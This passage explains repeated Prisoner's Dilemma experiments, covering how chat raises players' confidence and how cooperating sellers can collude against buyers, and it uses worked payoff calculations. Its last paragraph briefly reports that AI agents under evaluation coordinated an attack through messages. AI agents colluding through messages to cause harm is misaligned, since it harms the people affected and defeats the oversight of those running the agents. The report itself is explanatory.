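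### How confident a player has to be

Even where cooperation can be an equilibrium, a player has to believe that its partner will go along. Andres (2023), in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates how much difference that belief makes. Suppose each player chooses between the trigger strategy and always defecting, and let $p$ be the probability that the partner plays the trigger strategy. With the donation game's payoffs, the trigger strategy is the better choice if

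$$p \cdot \frac{2}{1 - \gamma} - (1 - p) \ge 3p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \gamma \ge \frac{1}{1 + 2p}.$$

In an experiment, $\gamma$ is the chance that the game continues. A player who thinks the partner is equally likely to use either strategy needs a $\gamma$ of at least 1/2 to cooperate. If a conversation raises $p$, the probability the player gives to the partner's using the cooperative strategy, to 0.9, the required $\gamma$ falls to about 0.36. Complete confidence lowers it only to 1/3, the minimum from the theory of the repeated game. Talk can therefore help when $\gamma$ is between 1/3 and 1/2, where cooperation is possible but too risky for a player who is unsure of the partner.

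Andres ran experiments with and without chat and varied the payoff a player gets for cooperating when their partner does not. Cooperation was higher with chat, but it still rose when this payoff increased. The players therefore seem to have kept some doubt about their partners after talking, because the payoff should not matter to someone who is certain their partner will cooperate.

In the 2021 study *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, groups of several people almost never cooperated without chat when the game had a 3/4 chance of continuing. Chat brought them to almost complete cooperation. But when the chance was 1/2, the minimum for cooperation to be an equilibrium in that game, 30 per cent of players cooperated at first and only 4.4 per cent did in later rounds. Talk could make players more confident in each other, but at that minimum any remaining doubt makes defecting the better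 choice.

These results support the distinction between talk that selects an existing equilibrium and talk that changes the payoffs. They also suggest that experiments with learned channels should vary the probability that a game continues. If learned messages help agents find cooperative equilibria, their effect should be largest where such equilibria exist but agents rarely reach them without messages, and should shrink close to the limit.

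### When the players' gain is somebody else's loss

Higher joint reward is good for the players but may harm others. Economists study repeated dilemmas partly because sellers face them. Dvorak and Fehrler point to case studies of cartels, groups of sellers that agree to limit competition, as evidence that communication matters for cooperation. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* describes the cooperation in its experiment as collusion. Buyers may therefore have reason to worry about an experiment in which chat produces almost complete cooperation.

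Suppose two sellers offer an item that costs 4 to make, and each charges 8 or 10. Twelve buyers would pay up to 10, and two would pay up to 9. Buyers choose the cheaper seller and split equally between the sellers if the prices match. A buyer's gain is the most it would pay minus the price.

| Prices | Sellers' profits | Joint profit | Buyers' total gain | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 10 | 36 and 36 | 72 | 0 | 72 |
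| One charges 8, the other 10 | 56 and 0 | 56 | 26 | 82 |
| Both charge 8 | 28 and 28 | 56 | 26 | 82 |

For the sellers, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which charging 10 counts as cooperating. If they meet repeatedly and the game continues with probability 0.8, the trigger strategy can sustain the high price, because it requires a probability of only about 0.71. If a conversation then gives the sellers enough confidence in each other to charge 10, their joint profit rises by 16 and the buyers lose 26. The difference of 10 is lost because two buyers who would have paid more than the item costs to make no longer buy it.

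None of the human experiments above included buyers whose losses could be measured alongside the players' gains. Joint reward has a different problem as a measure when people play against an AI. A person who exploits GPT-5.2 lowers the joint score, even though the points the AI loses are not income to anyone.

Agents can also use messages to coordinate harm outside a game. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents under test had coordinated an attack through messages. There was no comparison group without messages, so the report doesn't show how much they contributed.
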